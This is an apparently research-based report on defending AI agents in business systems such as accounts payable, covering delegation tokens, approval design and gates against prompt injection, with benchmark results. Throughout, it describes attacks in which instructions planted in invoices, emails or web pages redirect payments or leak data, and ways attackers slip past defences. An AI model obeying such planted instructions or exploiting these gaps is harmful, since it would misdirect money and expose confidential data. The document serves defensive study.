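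Retries can make the company pay twice. Suppose the agent sends a payment of $8,000 and the connection fails before the bank replies, so the agent doesn't know whether the bank has paid. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same identifier, which lets the bank recognise a duplicate. But an agent may make a new plan, and Zhou and Zhang point out that it may then change the arguments, split the request or switch tools. The bank might receive two requests for $4,000 with new identifiers and no sign that they repeat an earlier one. Software outside the model can prevent this by recording the $8,000 against the invoice and counting it as spent until the bank confirms what happened.

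### The fault in agents' plans

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for the fault in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for testing agents. They reviewed by hand the 66 tasks that needed at least two tool calls and judged that 56 could contain the fault, because an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call depended on it being unchanged. They then tried three countermeasures on an agent running on GPT-4o.

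| Countermeasure | How it works | Result on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Plans with the fault fell from 55 to 53 |
| State monitoring | Software stops the agent before it completes a pair of calls that a model has labelled as risky | It detected 25% of the faults in the benchmark's reference plans and 14% in the agent's own plans |
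| Tool fusing | Software combines a risky pair of calls into one operation | The average gap between the calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three combined, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls that the agent actually made) containing the fault fell from 12% to 8%. Out of 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight to about five. The researchers had found the fault by hand in 55 plans, far more than eight, which suggests that they counted faults differently in plans and in executed trajectories.

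The study measured opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks, and it covered only short gaps. Fusing two calls removes the model's processing time between them, but it does not shorten the eight hours a payment waits in a queue.

### Pages that change before the click

An agent that works through a browser can fail in the same way within a single step, because the page can change while the model decides where to click. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they built and five real websites. Their attacker controls the page and times the change, but plants no instructions in the page.

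| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up appears over the link that the agent has chosen | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that resisted layout changes chose elements from the page's code instead of clicking at coordinates. If the element was gone, the click usually failed instead of landing on something else. This did not help when the button stayed the same and the price beside it changed. An agent can also get stuck in a loop when a password expires before it can be used, since each retry takes just as long and the new password expires too.

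The researchers then added software to one of the agents, a sample application from OpenAI, that monitors the page's structure and layout while the model plans and cancels the click if anything relevant has changed. All 14 attack cases had succeeded against the unprotected agent, but none succeeded in ten runs each with the check in place. A written warning to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and reduced the gap from about 10 seconds, the time spent planning, to 0.13 seconds.

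Harmless changes, such as a rotating advertisement, can also stop the agent, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this may cause unnecessary alerts. The check also covers only the page in the browser. If someone edits the supplier file while the agent has an old copy of the record open, the page does not change, so the check detects nothing. The researchers suggest that browsers could let an agent submit an action with a condition, and the browser would carry out the action only if the condition still holds. The version number on the supplier record serves the same purpose in the company's own database.

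### Whose authority the agent uses

A business system also has to identify who is making a request. Companies give agents access in three main ways, which differ in what the system can check, what its log records and how easily the company can revoke that access.

| Access | What the business system can check | What its log records | How to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's own session | Whether the employee may do this | The employee, even if the agent acted | End the employee's session |
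| A shared service account | Whether the account may do this for anyone | The account, but not the user who asked | Disable the account for every user |
| The agent's own identity, acting for a named user | Whether the agent, the user and the grant all allow it | Both the agent and the user | Withdraw this agent's grant from this user |

A shared service account can give the agent even more authority than an employee's session, because it needs enough access to serve every user. Suppose 30 clerks use the accounts-payable agent and only two of them may read the contracts. All their requests reach the contract store from the same account, so the store must either refuse all 30 clerks or serve them all. If it serves them all, the agent's own software has to check each clerk's permission. If the software leaves that check to the model, a clerk without permission might get a contract just by asking.

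When the agent has its own identity, the contract store can apply both limits and serve the agent only when it acts for one of the two clerks. But the store has to support requests that name two parties, and many older business systems do not. The identity also doesn't establish whether the clerk or a line in an invoice prompted the request.

### From the manager to the tool

Authority is often delegated more than once. Suppose a finance manager may pay any supplier up to $50,000. She lets the agent pay this month's invoices up to $10,000 each and read contracts, purchase orders and the supplier file. The agent asks a sub-agent to compare one invoice with one contract, and the sub-agent calls the contract store. The sub-agent only needs to read those two documents, but if the agent gives it the agent's own credential, an instruction planted in the invoice could lead the sub-agent to make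 a $10,000 payment.

OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account, sets those limits through scopes, which are named permissions attached to a token, such as "read contracts". Scopes are often broad, and one called "make payments" may not specify an amount or a payee. An extension called token exchange lets the agent trade its token for a new one issued for the sub-agent. The new token can list everyone in the chain, from the manager down. Muruaga points out that the standard does not require software to narrow the permissions at each step, even when the token records the chain.

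His own design, the Agentic Principal Chain, does calculate one. It describes a grant by the resources R, the types of action A and the classes of data D that it allows, along with the combinations of actions X that it forbids. When a principal with grant S₁ delegates to an agent whose role allows S₂, the agent receives

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A sub-agent can do only what its own role and the delegating agent's permissions both allow, and the prohibitions from both apply. If the delegating agent may read contracts and purchase orders, and the sub-agent's role covers contracts and staff mail, the sub-agent can read only contracts.

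Cryptography can build this narrowing into the credential itself. The issuer of a macaroon, a type of token, uses a secret key k to calculate a signature s₀ = H(k, t) for the original token t. To add a restriction r, the holder calculates s₁ = H(s₀, r) and passes on s₁ without s₀. The next holder can add another restriction in the same way, but removing r would require s₀, which nobody can work out from s₁. The issuer knows k, so it can recalculate the whole sequence to check the signature it receives.

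Agents can together exceed an overall limit even when each agent's credential is narrowed. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates to two others, giving each permission to buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but the company ends up with two items instead of one. To prevent this, the software needs a shared record in which each agent reserves part of the overall limit before using it.

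### How well narrowing works in tests

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a broker that issues a new token at every step of a delegation chain. The token covers only the sub-task, expires quickly and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker also checks every tool call. In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, an attacker who had taken over a sub-agent could perform all 8,100 possible actions when the agents shared one broad credential, but an average of 1.5 with the broker.

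The contrast follows largely from the set-up, since the broad credential covered everything and the narrow one covered only the sub-task. A more useful finding is that the number of actions reachable with the narrow credential depends on the task and does not grow as the company connects more systems. Those one or two actions may still do harm if one is a payment.

The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. These were random or altered strings, which have almost no chance of passing a sound signature check, so 11 attacks on the design itself are better evidence. All 11 failed, including attempts to remove a restriction and to use a token derived from one the broker had revoked. As the researchers had expected, a stolen token did work when the attacker could also present the identity of the agent it belonged to. The tests did not involve a language model. Both researchers work for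 VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

Muruaga tested his design on AgentDojo, assuming that the attacker already controlled the model. In 609 combinations of a task and an attack, software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call.

| Attacker's aim | Success without the design | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Send data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the workplace | 0% |
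| Delete something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Alter something | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Most of this protection came from rules about forbidden combinations and from comparing actions with the declared task, not from narrowing. Muruaga tested delegation separately, in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all gave the expected result. Of the 18 attacks that got through on AgentDojo, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task, and four exploited a combination that no rule covered. On another benchmark, removing one pair from the forbidden combinations raised the data theft success rate from 0% to 39.9%.

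The design also reduced the share of user tasks that the agents completed. Across 949 combinations, that share fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. The design does not check most details of a call, so a payment to the wrong account could pass as a permitted type of action. An attacker can also split a forbidden combination of actions between two sessions, because the record of earlier actions resets with each session.

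### Where the standards stand

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the revision dated 28 July, makes authorisation optional. A connector that supports it over the web should use OAuth, while one that runs on the user's own computer should take its credentials from that computer's settings. Each token must identify the server it is for. A server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass on tokens it receives, so a calendar server cannot reuse the agent's token at the ledger.

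If the agent lacks a permission, the server should refuse the request and list the scopes it needs, and the agent's software can then ask for a token that includes them. This suits an agent that discovers its needs as it works. However, under the specification, the software should request the new scopes together with all those it requested before. An agent that needed to search staff mail for one invoice may therefore keep that access for the next. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes PORTICO, a research system that withdraws each permission when its subtask ends.

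*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that the connections in an MCP system may cross several services and organisations. The specification secures each connection, but according to Dantuluri and Sundi it does not narrow a grant as it passes from one agent to the next, or trace it back through the chain to the person who gave it. By default, the popular agent-building toolkits LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of Dantuluri and Sundi's eight requirements. Many companies have yet to adopt even the existing rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers in which over 40% offered tools without authentication, and all 119 of the OAuth servers tested had at least one flaw.

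The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), on how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). The paper proposes a project to demonstrate ways of doing this, but gives no rules that a company could apply now. NIST accepted comments until 2 April (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*) and received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session dated 10 November.

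### Cancelling a grant

A manager who sees something suspicious may want to withdraw the agent's grant at once. Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of withdrawing it depends on how far each operation has progressed.

- If the agent has not yet read a file, withdrawing access prevents it from doing so.
- If the agent has already copied the file into its context or notes, the company needs separate controls on the copy.
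- If the agent has submitted a payment, only the bank can stop it.
- If the agent has emailed a contract to a competitor, nobody can recall it.

Some systems check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so a cancelled token keeps working until it expires. An agent that handles 2,000 invoices in an eight-hour day could process another 250 after cancellation if its tokens last an hour, or about 21 if they last five minutes. Cancellation also has to reach every sub-agent, since each may hold its own token. A shared sub-agent complicates this, because cancelling one manager's grant should not stop work that another manager has authorised.

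### What an approval must fix

An approval is only as precise as the request. If a manager approves "the payment to Northfield Packaging", the agent could use that approval for a different amount, a different account or a second payment next week.

| The approval should fix | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The operation | The agent uses approval for a payment to change the supplier's record |
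| The recipient, including the account number | The money goes to a new account under the same supplier's name |
| The amount and currency | A $900 invoice becomes a $9,000 payment |
| The data, such as the exact invoice or the text and attachments of an email | The agent attaches a contract after the manager has read the email |
| The expiry, including the number of uses | The agent pays twice, or pays after the facts have changed |

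Muruaga's design does this with a single-use approval token. Software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, from the exact action, its details and the session, and calculates it again before the action runs. Changing even one digit of the account number produces a different hash. Including the supplier record's version number in the hash would also cancel the approval if someone edited the record in the meantime.

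The approval must also take effect before the action begins. Rashidi describes a flaw that let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust it. Another flaw let a malicious project steal the user's Anthropic keys before the user had confirmed that they trusted it. Later versions fixed both flaws.

### Approval fatigue

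People stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. Suppose a manager receives 100 requests a day and one in 5,000 is fraudulent. She will see a fraudulent one about every 50 working days, after approving thousands of genuine ones. Spending two minutes on each request would take more than three hours a day, so she is likely to spend a few seconds.

Rashidi cites a review of 290 reports of agents misusing files, which found that products often gave users a choice between unrestricted access and constant requests for approval. Users who tire of the requests are likely to choose unrestricted access. Some set-ups, such as the Zapier connector in the Gemini CLI attack, skip confirmation by default.

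One remedy is to ask only about actions that matter. Muruaga gives each action an impact score,

I = w₁ρ + w₂B + w₃σ

where ρ measures how hard the action is to undo, B how much it affects and σ how sensitive the data are, each from 0 to 1. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect the company's priorities, and the software asks for approval if I exceeds a threshold. With equal weights of one third, a payment that scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 has an impact of 0.6, while an internal calendar entry that scores 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 has an impact of 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would send only the payment to the manager. The company still has to choose the numbers, and a threshold high enough to spare her most requests may let through an action that she would have refused.

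Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and grouping related operations into one request. The manager could approve 30 listed payments together. But a long list is easy to approve without reading it, and an approval that covers future payments without listing them is close to a standing permission.

### When the screen and the action differ

A careful manager can still approve the wrong thing if the screen is misleading. The agent may have written the description itself after reading a false claim. The screen may shorten a long file name or leave out someone CC'd on an email. The details may also change after she reads them, as the ticket price did in the browser tests.

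The safest arrangement is for conventional software to build the approval screen from the same data it will execute. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, SUDP, that works this way. The user approves a standardised description of the operation. A custodian separate from the agent holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches, so the agent cannot obtain approval for one payment and make another. The agent can still add an explanation, but the screen should show it separately from the payee, account number and amount.

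If a fraudster's account number is already in the supplier file, even an accurate screen may not alert the manager. She would have a reason to refuse if the screen also showed that someone changed the number three days ago and nobody has confirmed it with the supplier.

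## Putting the decision outside the model

A manager can carefully read only a few payment requests a day, so software has to decide the rest. Several research systems let the model propose any action, but software that the model cannot rewrite decides whether the action happens. This works only if the software checks every protected operation each time the agent attempts it, a requirement known as complete mediation. The software also has to get its facts from somewhere other than the model, as it does in the evidence-carrying design.

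The systems use three main mechanisms:

- Rules on calls and arguments set out which operations a task needs and which source may supply each detail.
- Capability tokens are signed permissions that software issues for one operation and that soon expire.
- Information-flow labels follow data through the system and restrict what it may influence and where it may go.

### Who may supply the recipient

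Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, and a web page contains an instruction to pay Mallory instead. A list of permitted tools doesn't help, because both payments use the same tool. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking. The paper pairs each user task in AgentDojo with each attack and finds that 42 of the 144 pairs in the simulated bank were of this kind.

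Their system, ToolFence, fixes the rules before the agent reads anything that an outsider could have written.

1. A separate model receives only the user's request and the company's own descriptions of its tools. It drafts a plan that lists the tools the task needs and how often the agent may use each one.
2. The plan also gives a source for every sensitive argument. The value must match the user's request or a trusted record, or it must appear in a particular field that a particular tool has returned during the session. The agent may choose only the arguments that are not sensitive.
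3. Conventional software compares each proposed call with the plan. In the same step it reserves one of the permitted uses, so two calls cannot both claim the last one.
4. If the plan lacks a step that the task needs, another model reviews a request to add it.

In the example, the plan allows one payment of $100 to BillPay. The software refuses the payment to Mallory because that name came from a web page, which cannot add permissions. If the bank's reply goes missing, the one permitted payment stays reserved until someone finds out whether it went through, which prevents a retry from paying twice.

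ToolFence reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0% for an agent running on Qwen3-max, averaged over six wordings of the planted instruction. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On a subset of 200 cases, the average time per task rose from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds.

The source rules provided much of the protection. Removing them in a test on another benchmark raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the option to add steps hardly changed security, but it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. That was below the 40.1% it completed with no defence, so a plan fixed at the start was too rigid.

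ToolFence was much less effective against long attacks, which spread an instruction over several emails, files and calendar entries until the harmful action looks like a necessary step. These still succeeded 29.4% of the time, down from 76.3%. Li, Cao and Xiao attributed some of the failures to the reviewing model, which sometimes approved permissions that were too broad. They tested ToolFence with attacks that other researchers had developed against a different model, so an attacker who adapted to ToolFence might succeed more often.

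Like PIPES, ToolFence checks only where a value came from. If a user asks the agent to pay a particular bill, the reviewing model's instructions allow payment to any recipient named on the bill, so the altered invoice could pass the check. For supplier payments, the company needs a stricter rule that takes the account number from the supplier file.

### A permission for one payment

An agent's ordinary credentials often stay valid for a whole session. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) proposes giving the agent a separate permission for each tool call. When the agent proposes a call, the software checks seven conditions, including the source of sensitive arguments and whether the agent has completed any required earlier step. If all seven hold, the software issues a capability token that names the agent, the session, the operation, the resource and the purpose. A gateway checks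 the token before passing the call to the tool.

In the sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the agent must already have permission to check the balance. A payment queued from morning to evening would need a new token, so the software would have to repeat its checks close to the time of payment. The recipient must also have support from a trusted source, such as the clerk's request. The name may appear in an untrusted email as well, but the email alone is not enough.

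The model generates the stated purpose of each call, so that purpose is not evidence of good behaviour. Stating a purpose only stops the agent from obtaining a token for one purpose and using it for another.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8. Each refused call or abnormal result multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row reduce it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. After the second, the agent loses its permission to change anything, and after the third it loses all its permissions. This limits an attacker who keeps trying, but it may also let an outsider disable the agent. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, and each normal result closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. After a single refusal, the agent would need about 79 normal results before it could pay anyone again.

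| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with it | Fall in harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Every check took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only tried to get the agent to write something, which involves no tool call. The rest changed an argument that the policy did not protect, or supplied a value through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. The zeros for GPT-5.4 come from a single run against each benchmark's standard attacks, and a better attack could use the same gaps in the policy.

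### Labels that follow the data

Tokens and source rules apply when a call is made, while labels apply from the moment data enters the system. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system in which every piece of data has a label that records whether the data is trusted and who may read it.

When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

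readers of the result = R₁ ∩ R₂

Suppose the clerk and the manager may read the ledger, and they and the warehouse staff may read the warehouse report. Under the cautious rule, only the clerk and the manager may read an answer based on both. This rule would have stopped the reply about the cartons.

FIDES can enforce two rules with these labels. An action with consequences may go ahead only if trusted data led to it, and data may leave through a channel only if all the channel's recipients are on the data's list of readers.

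Nobody can tell which part of a model's context influenced its output, so the output has to take the combined label of everything in the context. After an agent reads one invoice, all its later proposals are labelled untrusted. When Costa and colleagues applied these rules to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, with no attacker present, the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

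FIDES avoids some of this loss by hiding untrusted data from the main model. The software stores an email's text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text. If the task requires reading it, a second model without tools does that, and the software stores its answer in another variable.

The main model can also open a variable whose contents can take only a few values. For example, it could ask the second model whether an invoice should go through the purchase order plan, the contract plan or the staff mail plan, and allow no other answer. The answer then cannot contain an instruction to email a contract, but the sender can still influence it, and it can be false, like any plain value from an untrusted document. The version of FIDES that the researchers tested did not restrict answers in this way.

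With its rules on, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and allowed no successful injections, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent that had no such rules. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected and rejected them. With the rules off, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the main model from opening a variable and acting on its contents. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as scheduling a payment. The researchers consider those refusals correct. But paying bills from files is most of an accounts-payable agent's job, so the company would need some other way to approve such payments.

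CaMeL, an earlier design, separates the two jobs more strictly. One model writes a complete program from the user's request before it sees any outside data, and a second model without tools extracts values from that data while the program runs. An interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it. In Li, Cao and Xiao's tests with Qwen3-max, CaMeL also stopped every AgentDojo attack, but the agent completed 43.1% of harmless tasks instead of 66.3% and averaged 81.7 seconds per task. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median task. Both sets of results come from researchers proposing competing defences, who had no particular reason to tune CaMeL for speed.

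One drawback of CaMeL is that the first model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, so someone must describe the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that agents needed these descriptions to complete a reasonable share of tasks, and describes writing them as a modest job that a company does once for each set of tools.

### A ceiling set by the data's owner

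The person who builds an agent is often not the person responsible for the data it reads. Under Millstone and colleagues' gate, which they call out-of-band policy enforcement, the two write separate policies. The data's owner limits what any agent may do with it. The builder can narrow those limits for a particular agent but cannot widen them. If the owner of the supplier file forbids agents to change bank details, nobody in accounts payable can give the agent that permission.

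The gate can remove records, delete fields or mask part of a text before the model sees a tool's output. Millstone and colleagues added these controls in stages to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With limits on records alone, 46.7% of trials passed without a leak or a forbidden change. The pass rate rose to 69.4% with field deletion, 88.6% with the addition of whole-field masking and restrictions on changes, and 100% with the further addition of masking for sensitive patterns within text.

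Written instructions took effect later, mainly when the agent wrote its final answer. Across four models, telling the agent to protect certain data reduced the share of final answers containing an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the instructions. Using a second model to review the agent's answers had the same weakness, because the agent had already read the data and made its changes before the review.

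An attacker that could rephrase its request after every reply caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with written instructions alone, and in 2 of 227 with both the instructions and the gate.

### What the protection costs

| System and test | Failures without it | Failures with it | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% | 1.63 times the time |
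| CaMeL, same test | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 43.1% | 12.95 times the time |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 81.5% | 78.4% | Under 0.2 ms per check |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 152 injections | None | 98.8% (banking) | 52.5% (banking) | Extra model calls to read hidden text |
| Out-of-band enforcement, four models | 57.6% | 0.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% | No extra model calls |

The rows are not a ranking of the systems. The first four tests all used AgentDojo, but with different models and attacks, and the last row repeats the earlier comparison of written instructions with and without the gate.

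The fall in completed tasks also means different things for different systems. Twelve of the 71 tasks in the out-of-band test asked for something the policy was meant to deny or hold for approval, and these counted as unfulfilled. Agents fulfilled 90% of requests on the five tasks the gate was meant to leave alone, but five tasks are too few to show how often the gate would obstruct ordinary work. The losses with CaMeL and FIDES are more of a problem for a business because they include harmless tasks that users would reasonably expect an agent to finish.

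### The invoice at the gate

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from Northfield Packaging. The invoice is a scan, and a fraudster has changed the account number. Before the agent opens the scan, the software sets the source of each payment detail. The supplier must come from the clerk's request, the account number from the supplier file, and the amount from the purchase order, up to $10,000. The agent then reads the scan and proposes a payment.

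| Detail | Model's proposal | What the gate compares it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Northfield Packaging | The clerk's request and the supplier file | Accepted |
| Account | The number on the scan | The account in the supplier file | Refused |
| Amount | $8,400 | The purchase order and the limit | Accepted |
| Number of payments | One | The ledger, which shows no earlier payment | Accepted |

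The gate refuses the whole payment because one detail fails, and a clerk calls Northfield on a number from the company's own records.

The company could go further and remove the account number from the payment tool's inputs. The agent would name the supplier, and the software would look up the account. The scan could then never redirect a payment, but the company should still compare the number on the scan with the one on file, since a mismatch may be its only sign that someone is forging invoices.

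Some bad payments still pass the gate. Suppose a repair firm works for four hours at $150 an hour and bills for six. An employee's email confirms the repair, the account is correct, and $900 is well within the limit. The gate approves the payment, and the company loses $300. A human clerk might miss this too. Catching the overcharge requires knowing how long the repair took, so the company has to check a record of the hours or ask the employee who ordered the work.

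The clerk can also supply a false value. In one of Li, Cao and Xiao's tests, ToolFence accepted 5 of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. If a clerk copies an account number from a fraudulent email into a request, a rule that treats the request as trusted will accept the number.

An outsider may also only want to change what a model writes. Costa and colleagues point out that an email can make the second model in FIDES write an empty summary without breaking any rule. An invoice could similarly lead it to write a reassuring note for the supervisor.

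### Labels on scans, recordings and summaries

A label is useful only if it survives every conversion. When software extracts text from a scan, transcribes a call or summarises a meeting, the result should take the label of whatever it came from. *SPA* (2026) gives a general rule for a step s that uses the values x₁ to xₙ:

λ(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

Here λ is a label, ⊔ combines labels by keeping the restrictions of each, and pc is the label of whatever caused the step to run. If a call requires trusted arguments, SPA blocks it when any argument is untrusted. Under the labeling rule, a meeting summary that includes a supplier's remark about a new bank account is untrusted, even though the company's notetaker wrote the file.

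Applying the rule to images and sound is harder than applying it to text, for several reasons.

Converting a file may lose its security label. A transcription service returns words, which have no label unless the company's software attaches the recording's label to them. The safest default is to treat unlabelled material as untrusted. A stable identifier for each file would help. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of how well agents use tools with pictures, stores every image under an identifier that later steps can refer to. The test does not concern security, but a security label could be attached to the same record.

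One file may also mix trusted and untrusted sources. A scanned invoice can carry a supplier's text and an employee's approval stamp, and a recorded call contains both the supplier's words and the clerk's. If the whole file gets one label, that label has to be "untrusted", even though it also covers the stamp and the clerk's words. Labeling each speaker separately could be more precise, but the system would assign the wrong label if it mistook one voice for another.

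Web pages have the same problem. *SPIDES* (2026) labels individual elements of a page, so it can mark a customer's review as untrusted and the user's card details next to it as confidential. This works because its agent receives a text description of the page in which each element is separate. In a screenshot, the review and the card details are only pixels, so software would have to match regions of the image to elements in the page's code before it could label them.

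Source rules are harder to enforce when the source is an image. ToolFence checks that a value appears in the output of the tool that was supposed to supply it. If that output is an image that the model reads directly, the software has no text to search. It would need its own text recognition, and if that reads a 3 where the model read an 8, the gate will block a genuine payment. Comparing the proposed account with the supplier file avoids this problem because the check doesn't depend on how the model got the number.

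The results for ToolFence, CaMeL, AgentCap, FIDES and out-of-band enforcement all come from attacks in text, and the out-of-band enforcement tests excluded even formatted text. The evidence certificates described earlier used text recognition on screenshots, and researchers have tested screen detectors and speaker checks on real images and sound. But those tests did not follow a label from a scan or a recording to a payment. A company can expect a check against the supplier file to work as well for scans as for emails, but it has much less reason to assume that its conversion software will preserve labels.

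### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels that spread too easily can stop all work. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) assumes that a label spreads in two ways, when one tool's output feeds another tool and when one agent passes context to another. Agents with a memory also keep what they have received. Suppose 20% of a company's files contain something from an outsider, and an agent writes a report from ten files chosen at random. The report is trusted only if all ten files are, which has a probability of

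0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Other agents then read the report, and their work becomes untrusted too. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that this can quickly make an agent's context too restricted, and presents the two-model pattern of CaMeL and FIDES as a remedy.

It also helps if the software labels each field of an invoice record separately, so that a date added by the company's mail server can stay trusted while the supplier's text does not. For cases that finer labels don't resolve, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two controlled exceptions. Endorsement lets a company treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, and declassification lets it release particular confidential information. A clerk who has confirmed a supplier's new account number by phone could endorse it for payments to that supplier. The approved list of facts that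 suppliers may learn, such as their own payment dates, is a form of declassification.

Each exception is also a place to attack, and frequent endorsements would bring back approval fatigue.

### Who writes the rules

The most practical objection to these systems is that someone has to write the policies. For AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a separate policy for each of AgentDojo's four workplaces from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks. A company does not have a complete list of its future tasks, so its first policy would probably fit less well.

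Policies can also contradict themselves. The researchers wrote a program to inspect policies, and it found that a customer service policy could never allow the agent to delete a customer because two of its rules conflicted. The banking policy had a similar fault. Such a program can find contradictions, but it can't detect that a consistent rule is mistaken. If the owner of the supplier file mistakenly allows agents to change bank details, out-of-band enforcement will allow those changes.

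The tools often lack the descriptions that policies need. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers declared the format of their output. Software cannot delete a confidential field or label it separately without a description of the output's fields. The company then has to ask the tool's supplier for one or write and maintain its own.

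A model can draft the policies with less human work, but it makes errors of its own. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which a model writes the policy for each task. With GPT-4o, agents completed 68.0% of harmless tasks under Progent, compared with 78.4% under AgentCap's handwritten policies, often because the generated rules left out a legitimate value. Rules that are too loose are more dangerous, because they cause no complaints until someone exploits them.

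The timing of the draft also matters. ToolFence's planning model sees no outside material, so an invoice cannot influence the first plan. But when its reviewing model judges a single call, the software can give it an excerpt of up to 400 characters from the source of an argument. If a sender wrote that excerpt, they have some influence over the decision.

For accounts payable, the effort of writing rules seems acceptable because one policy can cover thousands of invoices. An agent that answers all kinds of correspondence would need far more rules.

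### Effects that the gate cannot see

A gate's decision depends on the information it has about a tool. If a calendar tool is described only as creating an event, the gate may lack the information that people outside the company can read the event. Millstone and colleagues accept that their system does not protect any operation or field missing from its description, and that the software must refuse it or leave it to another control.

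Agents that operate screens are the hardest case, because the gate receives a click at certain coordinates, not the details of the payment it triggers. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that place the check closer to the effect. One, ceLLMate, intercepts the requests a browser sends to websites. When the agent clicks a bank's payment button, the page sends a request that usually contains the payee and the amount, which software can compare with the grant. Someone still has to work out how each website formats its requests and update the rules when the site changes. Another system, AgentBound, restricts the program that runs a connector, so the connector cannot do more than its description states.

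Information can also escape through the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the agent emails a supplier only if a rival's contract contains a certain discount. Even if the email contains nothing confidential, its arrival reveals the discount to the supplier. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not prevent this. Preventing it would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent had read anything confidential, which they judged too restrictive to be useful.
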